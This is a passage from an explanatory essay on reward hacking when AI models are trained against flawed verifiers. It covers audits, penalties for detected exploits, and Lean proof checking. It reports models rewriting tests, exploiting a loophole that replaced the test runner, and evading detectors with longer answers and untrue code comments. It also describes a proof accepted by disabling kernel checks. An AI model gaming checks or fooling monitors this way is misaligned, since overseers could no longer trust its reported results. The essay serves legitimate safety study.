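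Thaman then made several changes at once, including hiding unnecessary files, protecting the ones used for grading, enforcing strict output formats and checking intermediate steps. Across all the models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could usually do the work without cheating.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding any new ways to cheat. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. These are five of them:

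| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but the pattern across all 13 models could not. A developer who measured cheating only on easy tasks would underestimate it.

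The 0.8% may be an underestimate, because Thaman's software detected exploits using fixed rules and could have missed new kinds. The models had also finished training, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from thousands of attempts to get around the new protections. A low rate here also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested newer models on 21 games with planted flaws and found that how often a model cheated in one setting didn't predict how often it cheated in another.

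### Auditing some of the accepted answers

The verifier's marks can't show which accepted answers are wrong, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers, using a reliable method to check whether they are correct, and then adjusting training to make the errors less likely.

Making an accepted error less likely can also make rejected answers more likely. For example, the earlier model with one adjustable score per answer might give the correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted error 40% and a rejected answer 30%. The most direct way to make the error rarer is to lower its score by 0.24 and raise each of the others by 0.12 (all multiplied by the strength of the adjustment). The correct and rejected answers then become more likely by the same amount, so fewer answers pass overall.

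Moya and colleagues avoid this by removing the part of the adjustment that would change the pass rate. Let $g$ be the direction of change that raises the pass rate fastest, and $h$ the one that raises accepted errors fastest. They add the following to each ordinary training step, where $\lambda$ is the strength:

$$-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{g\cdot g}\,g\right).$$

In the example, this raises the correct answer's score by 0.18, lowers the error's by 0.16 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.02, each multiplied by the strength $\lambda$. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the adjustment makes errors rarer without changing the pass rate, it must make correct answers more common by the same amount. Ordinary training still pushes the error up, and in this example $\lambda$ has to be above about 0.74 to outweigh that.

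The researchers tested this on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had produced a model that nearly always passed but was almost never correct. The model was correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them. This was a favourable case, since the errors were easy to recognise and the researchers could audit answers perfectly.

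The guarantee assumes that the audits are accurate, that they cover the errors the model makes, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Developers can audit a random sample instead of every accepted answer. If they audit a quarter of the accepted answers and count each error found four times, the estimate is right on average. But with very few audits, the estimate is so noisy that a single adjustment might go in the wrong direction. And if a certain kind of answer is never audited, errors of that kind can keep growing.

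Egashira and colleagues tried a blunter method, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. When the flaw had only stalled learning, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to restart it. When the flaw had caused a collapse, as with the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python", using the perfect verifier on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but using it on every second step prevented it.

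Even then, the models usually kept writing whatever triggered the flaw, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier passed every answer, so the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. This is tolerable if the trigger is a stray word, but it means a developer can't expect occasional reliable checks to remove a bad habit.

### Penalising suspected exploits

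Another approach is to run a detector during training and act on what it flags. In one set of experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and left a loophole that let its code replace the function that ran the tests. Before this training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in fewer than 0.1% of attempts. Afterward, 79% of its answers passed only because of the loophole.

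The researchers compared reducing the reward for a flagged attempt with leaving the attempt out of training. With a detector that never made a mistake, reducing the reward kept cheating near zero, and leaving flagged attempts out kept it below 1%. Both models also ended up better at programming than a copy trained without the loophole, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

With a detector that was right 90% of the time, reducing the reward failed in one run. An attempt earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing. The penalty took away the 3, so a detected cheat still earned 0.5 while an undetected one earned 3.5. If the detector catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns on average

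$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8.$$

An honest attempt that failed got a reward of only 0.5. On a problem the model couldn't solve, cheating therefore still got more on average, and it would have got slightly more even if the detector had caught 99% of cheating. With a penalty of 4 instead of 3, cheating would have averaged −0.1. But the detector also flags some honest attempts, and a larger penalty would reduce their reward too.

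Once the detector affects the reward, the model can also learn to evade it. In the runs where cheating became established, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, the model's answers became much longer, and the language model used as the detector was much less accurate on long answers. In another, the model wrote more comments in its programs, some of them untrue. There were too few such runs to rule out coincidence.

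An imperfect detector can still work. One detector read the model's internal activity and was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalising what it flagged prevented cheating in every run. The language-model detector was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalising what it flagged gave some protection, although the model learned less about programming because the detector flagged so much honest work.

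Wu and Tang's method, which also uses the model's internal activity, was less complete. According to Gupta and Joshi, it cut the rate at which Phi-4-mini rewrote its tests from nearly 100% to 24.9%. The model then really solved 12.0% of problems, nearly as many as the copy that could never edit the tests.

### Why a proof checker is hard to fool

Formal proof is the strongest case for a pass/fail check. In Lean, a core program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so a confident tone or a familiar phrase doesn't affect the result. A proof also has to hold for every case its statement covers, while a set of tests tries a program on only a few inputs.

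On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by reading. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

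- Experts had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The wording of the statement couldn't have been chosen to suit the proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge hadn't added an extra assumption. One of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

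The software around the kernel is easier to exploit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Rajan found a similar weakness in a Terminal-Bench task, where an attacker got a proof accepted by adding a command that switched off part of the kernel's checking. Developers can guard against such tricks by exporting the finished proof and running it through a separate checker, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis.

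### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether someone has translated the problem into Lean correctly.

Some mistranslations come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The rule "if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*" is therefore true in ordinary arithmetic but false for Lean's natural numbers. A translator who picks the wrong type of number can turn a true statement into one that nobody can prove. Other mistakes make a problem easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one problem that asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part.

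Vacuous statements often have assumptions that contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The idea came from a theorem whose Lean version had two assumptions that couldn't both be true. That version had passed an earlier check because it looked faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language.

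The 4,833 findings mentioned earlier come from automatic checks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. Many findings are only warnings, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total isn't an error rate. But 398 findings have a mechanical proof, and these include counterexamples. The checks can't determine whether a provable, non-vacuous statement matches what its author meant. The researchers tried using language models for this, but the models' findings still needed human review.

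This problem didn't arise with the Riemann hypothesis because it is a single famous statement that specialists had plenty of reason to get right. A developer who trains a model on thousands of automatically translated problems can't give each one that much attention. This is why the Lean check accepted some wrong majority answers.

### Whether every check needs another check

A sceptic could object that all these remedies only move the problem. A stricter verifier may have bugs, an auditor can make mistakes, and someone has to check that a formal statement means the right thing. Rajan's work supports the objection. The judge meant to confirm the repairs was unreliable, and Rajan also found two faults in the software for checking them, neither of which had produced an error message.

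Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but a program can check the proof in half an hour. People still have to trust something, but they only have to examine one statement and a few proof checkers instead of 17 million lines. Using several independent checkers helps further, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one.

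I find the reply convincing for formal proof, but it covers less of the rest.

The other remedies mostly need a reliable answer to compare the model's answer with. Rajan had the project's own fix, Egashira and colleagues had a program that could do the arithmetic, and Moya and colleagues knew the rule for replacing the digits. A developer who wants a model to solve a new problem has no such answer. A proof checker can work without one, but it needs an exact statement of the task. Nobody has formally defined, for example, what code a project's maintainers would accept, so a person still has to read and judge work like that.
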